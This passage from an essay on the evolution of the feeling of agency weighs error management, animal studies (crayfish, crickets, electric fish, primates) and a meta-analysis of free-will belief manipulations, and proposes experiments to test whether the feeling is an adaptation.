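The second rule leads to nearly twice as many mistakes (85 against 45) but a third less harm. It is still informative, since the monkey caused 60 per cent of the falls it attributes to itself and only 5 per cent of the others. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss call this kind of reasoning "error management".

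Some evidence fits a bias towards claiming authorship. Wegner describes an experiment in which people saw the word "deer" five times in what seemed to be a separate task, then typed letters at random for five minutes without seeing the screen. When they later rated how far they had authored various words, they rated "deer" and "doe" higher than other words, although they had typed none of them.

But people also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognize actions as their own. In facilitated communication, a helper steadied the hand of a person who could not speak so that the person could type. When researchers used headphones to ask the helper and the typist different questions, the typed answers matched the helper's questions. The helpers had been producing the messages, often without any sense of doing so. A general bias towards claiming actions as one's own would not predict this.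 One could reply that wrong claims do more harm in some situations than in others, but unless someone measures that harm separately, the reply could explain any result.

An animal can also act as if something is true without feeling that it is. People insure their houses against fire without believing there will be one. The monkey could likewise keep shaking branches without any false impression of what it had done. The fact that some mistakes do more harm than others therefore explains why an animal might act on weak evidence of its own agency, but it doesn't show that the animal needs a misleading feeling to do so.

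### Crayfish, crickets and electric fish

If other animals control their actions in much the same way as people, this kind of control probably did not evolve for talking or assigning blame. Schurger and colleagues cite studies that found a build-up of brain activity before movement in monkeys, rodents, fish and crayfish. Crayfish have no cerebral cortex, so a build-up does not require one. Even in mammals, it may arise from interactions between the cortex and deeper structures such as the basal ganglia.

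In 2010, Katsushi Kagaya and Masakazu Takahata reported that some neurons in the crayfish brain became active more than a second before the animal started walking of its own accord, but stayed quiet when they prodded it into walking. Other neurons seemed to cancel a walk that the first group had begun to prepare. Crayfish may therefore have something like Libet's veto, though presumably not a conscious one.

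People and crayfish could have evolved this activity separately rather than inheriting it from a common ancestor. A build-up will appear in the average of any system that drifts until it crosses a threshold, as it does in averaged charts of share prices. The crayfish result is better evidence that a build-up before spontaneous movement can exist without language or culture than of how human intentions evolved.

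Animals also have to distinguish what they do from what happens to them. A singing cricket is loud enough to drown out other sounds, and in 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a nerve cell that helps it cope with its own noise. The cell fires in time with the commands for singing and dampens the cricket's hearing neurons. When the researchers made the cell fire in a cricket that was not singing, those neurons responded less to sound.

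Some fish sense their surroundings by giving off electric pulses, and they have to discount the direct effect of each pulse on their own sense organs. They can learn what to discount. In 1981 Curtis Bell repeatedly paired a fish's command to produce a pulse with an artificial electrical stimulus. When he removed the stimulus, the command alone evoked roughly the opposite of the response the stimulus had produced. The fish's brain had learned to predict the stimulus and subtract it.

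These are simple versions of the prediction central to the comparator account. They show that a fairly simple circuit can let an animal treat the effects of its own movements differently from other events. This counts against the argument that people need a feeling of agency merely to tell their own acts from other events, because a cricket does part of this with a few cells. The feeling must either do something more or simply accompany the circuit's activity.

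### Which cursor is mine?

Other experiments have tested whether apes and monkeys can pick out what they control. In 2011 Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga gave chimpanzees a trackball that moved one of two cursors on a screen, while the other replayed earlier movements. The chimpanzees could identify the cursor they had been moving. In 2012 Justin Couchman had rhesus macaques and people move an icon with a joystick while a second icon partly matched their movements. Both species could tell which icon they controlled, although rhesus macaques usually fail to recognise themselves in a mirror.

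This goes beyond cancelling a sound, because the monkey has to use the information to make a choice. But it could succeed just by noticing which cursor moves when its hand does. People may do the task the same way and also have a feeling of agency that they can describe. The monkey's success doesn't show whether it has that feeling too.

Animals seem to like having an effect. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, mice preferred pressing a lever that moved over one that didn't, and monkeys preferred a lever that turned on a light over one that did nothing. According to Frith, monkeys learn from the rewards that other choices would have brought, as well as from those they receive, which is part of what regret helps people do. For example, a player who loses with stone to paper in a game of stone, paper, scissors can learn that scissors would have won.

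Frith has argued that other animals have no experience of agency, because people create that experience by discussing their actions with one another. The evidence doesn't establish this. Animals can't describe what they feel, but babies can't either, and they still feel pain. His argument is more convincing for the feeling of responsibility, which involves ideas about blame and excuses that a monkey is unlikely to have.

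### Changing beliefs about free will

If a feeling of free choice supports good conduct, undermining it should make people behave worse. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will. These people cheated more on a test than people who had read a neutral passage from the same book. Other researchers then reported that similar texts made people less helpful, more aggressive and less inclined to punish wrongdoers.

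Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 such experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). They found that the texts, statements and videos reduced belief in free will, but only by 0.29 standard deviations. About 61 per cent of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average person who had seen the arguments against it. The effect was smaller when people answered the questionnaire at the end of the experiment rather than straight away.

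The effects on conduct were less certain:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour in general | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

Only the first of these effects is clearly different from zero, and it came mostly from small studies, which are more likely to be published if their results are striking. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, all four effects fell to zero. The correction is unreliable for the last three outcomes because there were so few experiments, and the researchers say that a lack of evidence does not prove there is no effect. But the claim that people behave worse when they doubt free will now has little support.

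Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that beliefs about free will might matter so little because people who judge a wrongdoer consider whether that person was able to choose, without drawing on any general belief about free will. A juror can doubt that anyone has free will and still treat a thief differently from someone forced to steal at gunpoint.

These results are weak evidence about why the feeling of deciding evolved, because they concern belief in free will rather than the feeling itself. Someone can accept what Crick wrote and still feel that they decided to turn the page. To test the evolutionary proposals fairly, researchers would have to weaken that feeling. The meta-analysis counts only against the simpler idea that people need to believe in free will to behave well.

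### The feeling as a by-product

A trait can be universal and convincing without having a function of its own. Two of Wegner's ideas could explain the feeling of deciding as a trait of this kind, although he uses them in his own account. The first is that people readily see minds behind events. They attribute storms to gods and noises in the attic to ghosts, and once they have found someone responsible, they often stop looking for further causes. This habit presumably helps them deal with other people and with animals. If they applied it to themselves, they would see their own minds as the source of their actions.

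Children's development is compatible with this. Nine-month-old babies are more impatient with an adult who withholds a toy on purpose than with one who drops it. Children can't report the difference between moving a leg and having a knee-jerk reflex until about the age of five. So they may learn to recognise intentions in other people before they recognise them in themselves. But the comparison isn't fair, because only the older children had to explain the difference in words.

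The second idea is that minds can observe themselves only to a limited extent. Watching one's own thinking takes effort that the thinking needs. There may also be a logical limit, since a complete account of how a decision is being made would include its outcome, which does not exist until the decision is over. People would then be aware of a thought and an act but of little in between, and would connect the two. This explanation does not require the feeling to be useful, just as the blind spot in the eye need not be useful.

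A simpler possibility than an evolved illusion is that the feeling evolved because it is mostly right, as our ancestors' judgements of distance presumably did. Anyone who argues that selection favoured an illusion would have to show that being wrong brings some benefit that being right would not. People who overestimate their control might try harder, for example. That might explain exaggerated confidence, but it is less clear how it would help someone to be wrong about whether a conscious intention moved their hand.

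### What would count as evidence of an adaptation

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues were too quick to invent a use for every trait, and to invent another when the first failed. Evolutionary accounts of the feeling of deciding are especially open to this objection. Our ancestors left no record of what they felt, and almost everyone alive seems to have the feeling, so there is no obvious comparison group without it.

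A better test would separate the feeling of agency from the information that goes with it. For example, people could press keys to find out which ones earn money, with some results shown after a short delay. The delay should weaken their sense of agency, even though they still know that they pressed the key. If the feeling helps them learn, as Wegner's account implies, they should learn less from these trials. But delays also make learning harder in general, so the experiment would need a second group who watch the same keys and results without pressing anything. The results would be evidence that the feeling helps only if delays reduced learning more in the group that pressed the keys.

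Researchers could test the idea that some errors about agency are more harmful than others by changing the penalties for those errors. If people lose money when they wrongly claim to have caused a result, they should claim fewer results, and their sense of agency should also weaken. If only their answers changed, they would just be answering strategically to avoid losing money. Even a change in the feeling would not prove that it evolved for this purpose, since people may adjust it through learning. The case for evolution would be stronger if the same bias appeared early in childhood and in societies with very different ideas about blame.

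People with alien hand syndrome, who have no sense of agency over one hand, could provide another test. Researchers could reward certain movements of each hand and measure how quickly those movements become more frequent. If they increased as quickly in the alien hand as in the other, this kind of learning would not depend on the sense of agency, and the by-product account would become more plausible. If they increased more slowly in the alien hand, the missing feeling might be the reason, but researchers would first have to rule out the brain injury itself as the cause.
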